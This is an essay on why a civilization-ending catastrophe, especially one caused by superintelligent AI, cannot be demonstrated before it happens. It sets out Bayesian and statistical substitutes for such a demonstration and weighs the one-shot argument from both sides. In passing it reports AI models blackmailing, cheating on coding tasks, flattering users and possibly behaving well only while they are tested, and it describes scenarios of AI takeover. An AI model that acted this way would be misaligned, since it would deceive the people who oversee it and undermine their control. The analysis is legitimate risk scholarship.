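# Why a civilization-ending catastrophe cannot be demonstrated before it happens, and what evidence can stand in

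## The demand for proof and why it cannot be met in the usual way

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. The second kind includes an irreversible collapse of civilization and a lasting loss of human control over the future, whether to a government or to a machine. Possible causes include asteroid impact, nuclear war, engineered disease and advanced artificial intelligence. None of these has caused an existential catastrophe so far, and some people will not take the danger from AI seriously until someone demonstrates it. Others usually reply that a demonstration would come too late to be useful.

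Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each one. A deep global recession affects everyone, and a world war fought with conventional weapons might too, but he called such dangers endurable because humanity could recover from them. Even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade falls into that class. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that they threaten to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. That permanence is hard to observe, because people living through a collapse could see the damage but could hardly know that humanity would never recover.

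Demonstrating a catastrophe here means observing it or a full-scale trial of it, not inferring its probability from other evidence. For most hazards a full-scale trial is practical. A car maker, for example, can crash a car into a wall with dummies in the seats. With an existential hazard, the trial and the catastrophe may be the same event. Bostrom's first man-made example is the first detonation of an atomic bomb, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but the only full-scale test was to set off the bomb.

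Bostrom still counts that detonation as an existential risk because he thinks risk depends on what people are in a position to know at the time. If they cannot rule the disaster out, it has some probability for them, whatever physicists later discover. Throughout this discussion, probability has to mean the degree of belief that the available evidence supports, because an event that happens at most once has no frequency to measure.

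### How people ordinarily learn about hazards

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. A presidential commission traced the loss to a rubber seal that had stiffened in the cold, engineers redesigned the joint around the seal, and shuttles flew again in 1988. People have learned much of what they know about safety by investigating accidents and then fixing what caused them. This method requires that someone is alive to investigate and that there is a later chance to use the findings, two conditions that are easy to forget because they are nearly always met.

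People can learn from a disaster even when it destroys a whole town. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, described how Mount Pelée on Martinique rumbled and dropped ash in early 1902 while officials assured the islanders that they had nothing to worry about. On 8 May the eruption killed some 26,000 people in the port of St. Pierre, almost everyone in it. Sagan told the story to illustrate official denial, but it also shows how learning can continue after such destruction, because people elsewhere could study what had happened and use the lessons in other towns near volcanoes.

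Bostrom argues that trial and error stops working for the largest disasters. Dangerous animals, poisonous foods, epidemics, earthquakes, the chemical leak at Bhopal and the reactor accident at Chernobyl all belong to kinds of disaster that have happened many times, and human instincts and institutions developed by trial and error in dealing with them. He called this reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. He also concluded that people may find it hard to take such risks as seriously as they should simply because they have never witnessed such a disaster. If he is right, people who demand to see the disaster first are applying a sensible habit, learned from a long history of survivable accidents, to a case it does not fit.

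The claim rules out learning from the catastrophe itself, but people might still learn from smaller failures of the same kind. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that small meteors have struck the Earth and that these impacts help us estimate the risk from one large enough to end the species. He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

### Two obstacles

The shuttle inquiry needed investigators and a next flight on which to apply their findings. Extinction would leave no investigators, while some other disasters would leave many witnesses with no chance to use what they had seen. Writers on the subject often treat these two problems as one under the phrase "we only get one chance", but they apply to different outcomes. Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster, with names adapted from T. S. Eliot, are a convenient list of those outcomes.

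| Outcome | What happens | Who is left to observe it | What prevents learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nobody | No observers |
| Crunch | Humanity lives on but can never reach a more advanced stage, for instance after a collapse that has used up the easy coal and oil | People | They cannot rebuild |
| Shriek | An advanced civilization arises in a narrow and undesirable form, for instance under an unshakable world dictatorship | People or their successors | They lack the power to change it |
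| Whimper | An advanced civilization slowly and irrevocably loses what people value | Observers for a long time, perhaps not at the end | They cannot halt the process once it is under way |

AI appears twice in this scheme. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) among the bangs, where it annihilates humankind, and a flawed one among the shrieks, where it takes over and imposes the faulty goals someone gave it. So only some AI catastrophes would leave nobody to observe them. After a permanent loss of control, billions of people might still be alive and know what had happened.

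Extinction also takes time. If a disease killed everyone over eighteen months, many people would be alive to observe it for most of that period, and some would understand exactly what was happening. But like people in a permanent dictatorship, they would have learned this too late for anyone to act on it. The second obstacle is therefore the more general one for preventing a catastrophe, because prevention has to happen before the point of no return, which may come long before the last death.

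Extinction leaves no observers, which creates a separate problem for judging risk from history. People could never find their own extinction in the historical record, however likely it was, whereas survivors of a lasting collapse could in principle dig up evidence that it had happened. The absence of past catastrophes may therefore be weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely than that collapse is unlikely. Philosophers disagree about how much weaker.

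### The demand, and some replies to it

Jonathan Schell faced this problem before people worried about AI, in *The Fate of the Earth*, his 1982 book on nuclear war. He wrote that people usually wait for things to happen before they describe them, but that with a nuclear holocaust they would have to become "the historians of the future" (quoted in Global Governance Forum's *The Fate of the Earth and Jonathan Schell*).

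A year later, Sagan (1983) made the point more drily in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the continents, an effect soon known as nuclear winter. He observed that some of the resistance to such warnings came from their necessarily theoretical basis. The long-term consequences of nuclear war were "not a problem amenable to experimental verification—at least not more than once." Sagan was joking about the aftermath of one kind of war, though people now apply the line to theories of the end of the world in general. He did not offer the joke as an excuse for weak evidence. He opens the same article by saying that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims do, and he tried to meet those standards with several dozen war scenarios, a range of values for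 each uncertain quantity, and half a dozen confirming calculations.

By 1986 Sagan was complaining about the view that nuclear winter should stay out of policy as long as its effects were uncertain. He found it odd that the same people planned for the worst the Soviet Union could possibly do, yet assumed the best case for the climate until somebody unambiguously demonstrated a worse one. The insistence on certainty also held up research that might have reduced the uncertainty. According to Sagan, the American program paid for almost no biological studies, on the ground that scientists had to be sure of the physical conditions after a war before they could trace their effects on living things. He called that a prescription for never studying the biology, and pointed out that researchers could expose communities of organisms to a range of cold, dark and radiation without waiting for the physicists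 to finish.

His other argument is weaker. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with an unknown number of loaded chambers, and asked whether it would matter much if the number were one or five. It would not, but the comparison assumes that the revolver is probably loaded, which is usually what a sceptic about a newer danger disputes.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, is a sceptic of this sort about AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on the firm's website in June 2023, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, since AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He wrote that those who believe in the danger hold a non-scientific position, and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a "danger zone" was near.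 The only answer he reported hearing was that he could not prove it would not happen.

That answer is a bad one because it could be given for any imaginable disaster. But the questions differ. If the hypothesis is that AI will one day destroy humanity, no number of years without a catastrophe can falsify it, and nobody would survive to use the observation that confirmed it. Adding a date helps only a little, because people alive in 2051 could say that a prediction of extinction by 2050 had failed, but nobody could ever say that it had succeeded. The danger-zone question is much better because it is about signs that would appear beforehand, and a person who fears AI ought to be able to name some. Andreessen ought to be able to name some too, since his view that AI systems have no goals and will not develop any is also a claim about how machines will behave. The dispute has continued since,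 with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that humanity gets only one try at superintelligence and the AI company Mechanize replying that their story is unfalsifiable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also sceptics, but they begin *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) by conceding that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late." They add that governments still have to choose what to worry about, and do not spend much effort on alien invasion. If two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, any sensible listener would ask for evidence. That request is fair, and meeting it would not require aliens to have landed. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that asteroids pose an existential risk, though nobody has demonstrated it, because astronomers have observed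 thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often very large ones should occur. Bostrom gave much the same example in his footnote, but he and they disagree about whether anything comparable exists for AI.

### How evidence changes a probability

An observation can bear on a disaster that has not happened. Suppose engineers have built a dam but have never filled the reservoir behind it. From the design and the site, they judge that there is a 2 percent chance of a hidden defect that would burst the dam when the water reached the top. This starting estimate is called the prior. When the reservoir is half full, they inspect the foot of the dam and find seepage. They know from similar dams that 60 percent of defective ones seep at this stage, compared with 6 percent of sound ones.

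The Bayes factor is the number of times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, here 60 divided by 6, or 10. Bayes' rule says how to use it:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

A 2 percent chance is odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 49, or 10 chances in 59, so the posterior is about 17 percent. Counting dams gives the same result. Among 1,000 such dams, 20 have the defect, and 12 of those seep. Of the 980 sound dams, about 59 seep. So 12 of the 71 seeping dams, or 17 percent, are defective. The engineers now have a good reason to stop filling the reservoir, even though no dam has burst.

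If they had found the foot of the dam dry, the Bayes factor would have been 40 divided by 94, roughly 0.43, and the chance of a defect would have dropped to about 0.9 percent. Anyone who would count seepage as alarming must count its absence as at least slightly reassuring. If a theory of disaster fits every possible observation equally well, its Bayes factor against its rivals is always 1, so no observation can support it. The core of Andreessen's complaint, that some possible observations must count against a theory, is sound, and a theory can meet that requirement without a catastrophe happening.

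An actual burst would be the strongest evidence. Sound dams do not burst in this way, so the Bayes factor would be enormous and the posterior close to certainty. Weaker signs can also raise the probability considerably when combined. A second sign with a Bayes factor of 10 would raise the engineers' estimate from 17 percent to 67, provided it was independent of the first. Two people's readings of the same gauge would not be independent, so they would count as one piece of evidence.

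The conclusion also depends on the prior. Someone who started with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have reached only about 1 in 1,000 after seeing the seepage. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about whether to keep filling the reservoir.

Past nuclear tests provide almost no evidence for or against nuclear winter, Sagan's subject. Before the test ban treaty of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded hundreds of megatons of nuclear weapons in the open air, and no one had detected any effect on the climate. Sagan pointed out that the explosions came one at a time over many years, over desert scrub, coral atolls and tundra, where they set no fires. If nuclear winter is caused by burning cities, the tests should have produced no cooling whether or not the theory is correct, so the Bayes factor is close to 1.

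The dam example is easier than the real disputes because its figures of 60 and 6 percent came from other dams. For a catastrophe without precedent, the corresponding figures have to come from theory, lesser events or judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly against AI risk forecasts that nobody has a sound way to get them. Whether they are right depends on the quality of the indirect evidence, meaning any observation or calculation that bears on the probability of an event without being an instance of it. The kinds of indirect evidence are records of survival, near misses, scaled-down experiments and analogues, calculations from physical theory, knowledge of how a system works inside, tests of single steps in a longer chain, and expert forecasts.

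## What the one-shot argument proves and what it leaves open

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humanity gets only one try at alignment. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* define alignment as reliably getting useful work from a superintelligence without a catastrophe. The hardest part, they write, is the gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals, but after it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap," they say, but they have to work after it on the first try. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the passage to criticize it.

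A problem is one-shot if a sufficiently bad failure rules out a second attempt. Set out in steps, the argument that AI is such a problem, and that humanity will probably fail at it, goes like this:

1. Someone will eventually build AI systems that could kill or permanently overpower humanity if they tried.
2. If such systems do try, nobody will get a second attempt at making them safe.
3. So every useful test has to come earlier, on systems or in conditions where failure does not kill everyone.
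4. The dangerous systems will differ from the tested ones in ways that affect whether safety methods work.
5. What people learn from the tests will not be enough to make up for the difference.

The first three steps are enough to show that nobody can demonstrate the catastrophe in time to use the demonstration. Concluding that the catastrophe is likely requires all five steps, and the last two need separate support.

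### Whether there is a point of no return

Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work with AI, and they say their critics expect this work to destroy the world. They see no reason to expect a sharp line between the time before AI could do so and the time after. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer by building successive versions and fixing what went wrong, and they expect the same of AI unless it jumps instantly from helpless to all-powerful. Their example of intermediate power is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. They think AI systems will spend some time in this middle range, able to resist control only sometimes, and that people will use the time to notice and correct problems. They say OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and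 patching them.

This argument gives good reason to expect that people will have chances to learn. It gives less reason to doubt that the line exists, because a river that deepens gradually still has a point where a wader can no longer stand. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, responds with the example of the German invasion of France in 1940. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to study the first and rebuild its defences before the next arrived. A commenter on the essay gives a harder case. If a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, setting off one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful does not help. Small steps make later ones safer only if the early ones reveal something about what is coming.

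The length of the middle period still matters. A commenter on *The Problem*, another essay on the danger of superintelligence, estimated that a takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before anything was obviously superintelligent. That is one person's guess, but the commenter was sensible to treat gradual progress as something that changes the odds.

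The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, defines the line more exactly. AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage" when they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, and the first critical try comes when they first have that advantage. One system might have it alone, or several might have it only if they cooperated or happened to seize power at around the same time without any agreement. Carlsmith thinks people should make sure that no single AI ever gets this advantage, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. But the best defence against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligence, and people who rely on AI systems to restrain one another are in trouble if the systems all turn on them together. He expects that danger to be hard to avoid if development continues. Separate seizures of power over a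 longer period would be easier to deal with, because people could recover from one before the next. He also warns that people might not know when the first critical try was happening.

If "one-shot" meant only that extinction is permanent, it would add nothing to the word "extinction". A commenter named Matthew made this complaint under Yudkowsky's essay and asked whether an approaching asteroid and extreme global warming were one-shot problems too. Another reader replied that in a critical try, the attempt tends to prevent further attempts. An asteroid limits the time for attempts, but with enough warning, people could send a spacecraft to deflect it and send a second if the first failed. If they launch a hostile superintelligence, it may stop them from launching a better one.

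### Three failures that nobody could undo

Yudkowsky wrote his essay because he believes people in the AI field keep misunderstanding the phrase "only one try". Most of the essay is historical cases.

In November 1982, engineers on Earth sent new battery software to Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years. The new code overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, and NASA never regained contact. The lander's designers had provided for repairs by radio, but this repair made any further ones impossible. Yudkowsky compares provisions for remote repair to the wings of an aircraft, which hold it up but don't remove its weight.

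NASA launched another probe, Mars Observer, in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. The mission had cost $813 million. NASA knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

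Yudkowsky's remaining case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French planners left a gap at the wooded Ardennes because they thought an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, leaving time to bring up troops. The Germans came through faster and France fell. One commenter, citing the historian Bret Devereaux, objects that the line succeeded in its purpose of forcing the fighting into Belgium and that the French army then lost the battle, but even on that account France did not get to try again.

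Nobody could undo these failures, but some were easier to foresee than others. A reader of the essay suggested that engineers should have caught the Viking error by trying the update on a replica on Earth. Yudkowsky himself mentions that war games had suggested the Germans might come through the Ardennes, and that the French high command ignored the results. Of the three, only Mars Observer looks like a failure that ordinary testing would have missed. In the other two cases, indirect evidence was available before the one try, but the French ignored it and the Viking engineers did not gather it.

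Yudkowsky also chose these cases because they ended badly, so we cannot use them to estimate how often one-shot projects fail. Viking 1 landed on Mars on NASA's first attempt. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as something complicated that people got right the first time, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. One commenter noted that Germany, too, had only one try at its invasion plan.

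A former aerospace engineer in the comments gave something closer to a failure rate. Cubesats are very small satellites that universities and young companies build from standard parts. Up to about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The figure later fell to about 20 percent. The engineer thinks this was mainly because serious companies launched many copies of the same design and newcomers bought parts that had already flown. Each owner faced a one-shot problem, but the owners as a group improved a great deal by learning from one another's losses. This was possible only because a dead satellite harms nobody else. If the first hostile superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

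### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky writes that "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence." His main reason for distrusting tests on weaker systems is that an AI that can kill everyone is in a different position from one that can't, and may know it. Similarly, lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because he can work out when stealing is worth the trouble.

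Taken strictly, the one-shot argument is true by definition, since a test that could kill everyone is itself lethal. The open question is how well results from weaker or confined systems apply to systems that could kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in the comments that applying such results is much harder with AI than with machinery. Engineers can replace an astronaut with a dummy of the same mass because the spacecraft behaves the same way with either. An AI might recognise that it is in a test and behave well until the test is over. Researchers have begun to test AI models for this behaviour.

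Other researchers think Yudkowsky underestimates what people can learn before the critical try. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models on human feedback, made this objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. Yudkowsky had written that none of the difficulties he discussed was impossible for human science given a hundred years, but that people would have to face them "on the first critical try". Christiano agreed that they must get alignment right on that try, but accused Yudkowsky of sliding from this to the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment beforehand, which Christiano thinks is false. He wrote that researchers could already study toy models of alignment failure and work towards standards, not yet met, for understanding how an AI works internally. He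 also expected companies to keep training their systems as these gradually became more capable, so that no safety method would have to hold up through one enormous jump in capability.

Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, similarly complained that talk of a first critical try downplays the trial and error that comes before it. Carlsmith adds that people might catch AI systems attempting a takeover and learn from that. Christiano still expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

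Yudkowsky denies saying that people can learn nothing. He says Mars Observer came so close to working because of what NASA knew, but that this knowledge was still not enough. One of his defenders compares the dispute to a conversation in which Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent. Bob tells her not to downplay the importance of income in paying rent, which is a correct point but doesn't answer her question.

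Both sides therefore accept that there will be a critical try and that people can learn something before it. A commenter whom Marks calls Ryan pointed out under the essay that they disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will transfer to dangerous ones, and that historical analogies cannot settle this for AI. Good engineers can learn too little beforehand, as with Mars Observer, or enough, as with the Moon landing.

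Kokotajlo treats being a "first" try as a matter of degree. The first launch into orbit was clearly one, but sending astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely hardly counts. He suggests that people could make a dangerous AI less of a first try by testing it in very realistic conditions, and make the try less critical by adding layers of monitoring so that a failure does less damage.

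Marks sketched a model that leaves room for either view. At each level of AI capability there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and preparation with weaker systems can lower it. This repeats for a limited number of rounds, until the catastrophe happens or people have AI systems that can handle the problem from then on. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of catastrophe in each round, given survival until then, the total over n rounds is

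P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Five rounds with a 10 percent risk each, figures chosen only for illustration, give a total risk of about 41 percent. If preparation cut the risk in each round to 2 percent, the total would be about 10 percent. Nobody gets a second attempt in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the preparation. Kokotajlo uses the same arithmetic to show how quickly the risk can add up. Two critical tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, give a 5 in 9 chance of failing at least once.

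Yudkowsky has a separate reason for thinking the preparation will not help enough. He says good engineers succeed at one-shot projects partly because they only attempt things that ought to work for well-understood reasons. In his example, an aerospace engineer ordered to make a contagious virus that reverses ageing would refuse, because careful procedure cannot make up for not knowing what such a virus would look like. Yudkowsky puts safe superintelligence in the same class, and says that scientists understand ageing much better than they understand what goes on inside a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. This is a claim about the present state of the science, and it could be wrong or stop being true without making AI any less of a one-shot problem.

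### Whether anyone can test the claim

Marc Andreessen complained in 2023 that fear of AI is unfalsifiable, and Barnett and colleagues make a better version of that complaint in the Mechanize essay. They agree with Yudkowsky and Soares, whom they criticise, that nobody should insist on a demonstration, and they write that asking for a hostile superintelligence as evidence "would be unreasonable". They ask instead for a theory that makes predictions about earlier systems, which people can check. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences.

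People call quite different claims "unfalsifiable". Andreessen's complaint fits an undated prediction that AI will one day destroy humanity, but it fits the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, less well. If somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and humanity was flourishing a century later, the title would be false and everyone would know it. The claim is easy to refute in principle, but only by building the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

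A claim that a gram of some new poison kills everyone who swallows it is similar. Nobody should test it directly, but toxicologists can use the poison's chemistry to predict how a much smaller dose should damage cells in a dish, then test that prediction. If the cells are unharmed, the toxicologists have reason to doubt the theory, though perhaps not enough to risk swallowing a gram.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence of this kind. Their theory is that training gives AI systems strange drives that only partly overlap with being helpful. In an online appendix they list six kinds of misbehaviour by real models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users. They say the list looks just like what their theory predicts, and very unlike what we would expect if making AI nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human vices,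 so they fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives.

Both could be right, because a Bayes factor compares two hypotheses and each side compares a different pair. Blackmail and cheating are more probable if training often produces unwanted drives than if making AI nice is easy, but they may be no more probable if those drives are alien than if they are human. S.K., who annotated the Mechanize essay, points out that human drives would be little comfort, and that aligning machines that had them might be no easier than keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism would have been.

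Barnett and colleagues also call the theory unfalsifiable, yet they say that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing this. These complaints are in tension, because if the theory does predict plotting by today's systems, it is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it. S.K. replies that an AI that cannot take over has no reason to try. That may be correct, and what people can infer from everyday use of AI needs separate discussion. But anyone who relies on this reply has given up one possible test and ought to name another that present systems could fail.

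Barnett and colleagues have a stronger complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's record of prediction. They say the two foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and later maintained that their theory had been compatible with both developments. If so, the fit is not evidence for the theory. The optimists should also make predictions. Barnett and colleagues expect the failures of moderately capable AI systems to teach people what they need to know, and they could say what sort of failure, left unfixed for how long, would change their minds.

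### Why good evidence is hard to present

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) writes that he believes the danger is real, and that nobody should expect a conclusive argument for or against it. He gives three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes.

The most convincing case for the danger would describe a route to extinction in detail, but more detail would also make the route easier to follow. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would persuade far more people than saying that a superintelligence might invent one, but no responsible person would publish them. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. He sympathises, but he thinks the vagueness should be preserved.

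A strong enough argument can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Nielsen writes that if someone around 1940 had publicised a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. If they hadn't built them, nobody would have seen the warning come true, and some people would no doubt have called it a false alarm.

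His last paradox is that if a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence. So when someone worried about superintelligence tells a specific story, critics can reply that people would see it coming and guard against it. If the story is vague, critics can say that it is not evidence.

Nielsen thinks these obstacles hinder the sceptics too. Sceptics cannot refute a route to catastrophe that nobody will describe to them, and the fact that humans have not thought of an easy way to end the world is weak evidence that a much cleverer machine could not find one. He thinks the current arguments on both sides are not very good, mainly because the problem is so difficult, and that many people choose a position by "vibe and tribe".

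His first paradox could easily become an excuse for having no evidence. The good reasons for keeping a method of mass murder secret do not apply to most of what people disagree about. Researchers can test and publish a claim about how training shapes an AI's goals without telling anyone how to build a weapon.

### Why the argument does not make a catastrophe likely

Suppose, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, that a far more advanced alien civilization attacked the Earth. A bad enough defeat would rule out a second attempt at defence. Armies could not rehearse the battle, because they can practise only against other humans, who presumably differ from the aliens in important ways. So nobody could demonstrate the danger in time for the demonstration to help. This reasoning works as well for aliens as for AI, but it gives no reason to expect an invasion.

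Bayes' rule gives the same result. Until someone builds a machine capable of destroying humanity, people are certain to observe that no machine has done so, whether the eventual danger is 90 percent or one in a million. The Bayes factor is therefore 1. The one-shot argument explains why there has been no demonstration, so the lack of one is not evidence of safety, as a sceptic might claim, or of danger.

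The argument can still properly change some people's estimates. A rough calculation of the danger multiplies three probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(it goes badly wrong, if built) × P(nobody can recover, if it goes badly wrong)

Someone who had assumed that people would repair any failure afterwards, as they do with cars, should raise the last of these probabilities, perhaps nearly to 1. The other two should stay the same, since the lack of a second attempt doesn't make the first more likely to fail. In the alien example, recovery may be hopeless, but the product is still tiny because there is no sign that any aliens are coming. Carlsmith makes the same point with a bottle of water. Taking a sip is a critical try, since a person killed by poison in the water could not learn from the mistake. People drink it anyway because poison is extremely unlikely.

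AI differs from the aliens because companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, so the chance that someone succeeds is not negligible. The chance that it goes badly wrong needs separate evidence, and the pessimists do not really get that evidence from the one-shot argument. Yudkowsky calls the argument devastating when combined with even a slight understanding of why the engineering might be hard. Kokotajlo says he would expect humanity to succeed about two times in three if the only problems were a single critical try and people's usual optimism about their own projects. He reaches an 80 or 90 percent chance of failure on the companies' current plans by adding that there will be several critical tries, that the companies work in secret and race one another, and that their engineers understand AI far less well than the Apollo engineers understood physics. People can look for evidence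 on all of those points before anyone builds a superintelligence.

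## What a record without disaster can show

The fact that a disaster has never happened is evidence that it is less likely to happen, because safe things tend to go longer without failing than dangerous ones do. The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances the disaster has had to happen, and on whether those chances resembled future ones.

### The rule of three

Surgeons face a small version of this problem when they have never had a particular complication. During the boom in keyhole surgery, some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that the risk could still be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1 percent, but not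 that it is zero.

To derive the rule, suppose that each trial has the same probability p of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be, and the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

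p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound. The 95 percent is a convention, and someone who wanted 99 percent confidence would use 4.6 instead of 3.

The trials must also have been able to reveal the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. A six-week drug trial cannot detect a cancer that takes ten years to appear, however many patients it enrols.

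### Eighty years without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each of the roughly 80 years since then counts as a trial, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the risk is about 3/80, or 3.75 percent a year. The record therefore doesn't rule out a risk high enough to make a nuclear war in the next century almost certain.

The record also does little to help us choose between the estimates that people argue about. In *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, Rethink Priorities used historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the chance of such a war at about 0.38 percent a year. The table compares that figure with some others.

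| Annual risk | Chance of 80 years without war | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.38 percent | 74 percent | 32 percent |
| 1 percent | 45 percent | 63 percent |
| 3.75 percent | 5 percent | 98 percent |

The difference between an annual risk of 0.1 percent and one of 1 percent matters greatly to anyone planning for the next century. But the peaceful record so far is only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher (a Bayes factor of 92 divided by 45). Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. Favouring it by ten to one would take about 250 years of peace.

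The risk has varied since 1945, and was higher in 1962 than in 1992. The 3.75 percent is therefore a bound on the average risk over those years, and it applies to a future year only if that year is like them. Counting only wars also leaves out the close calls, and philosophers dispute whether survivors can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence that the risk was low.

With so little information in the record, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new dye for X-ray scans. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one have had no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old dye's risk, which is far too pessimistic if the dyes are similar. With a prior based on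 the old dye, they get an upper bound of 0.11 percent. With several priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance, they get upper bounds ranging from almost zero to 1.8 percent.

They warn against treating the upper bound as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and it had never given one. If the false-alarm rate was zero, she certainly had the disorder. Using the rule of three's upper bound for that rate gave a 1.8 percent chance that she had it, while using the average of all the plausible rates gave 5.3 percent. So the "cautious" figure would have made her parents less worried than they should have been.

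### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers have faced the same difficulty for decades. The most critical equipment on an airliner must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure.

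A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, engineers would need to run the software for three times that long without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it met the requirement. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers would expect to wait 114,000 years for the first failure if they tested ten copies at once, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

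Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayes' rule. They imagine an observer who starts with no useful opinion about the software and then watches it run for some time without failing. The observer should give even odds that it will run for as long again, so a thousand hours without failure gives even odds of another thousand. To reach even odds of a million hours after a test that short, the observer must have more or less believed beforehand that the software would run that long.

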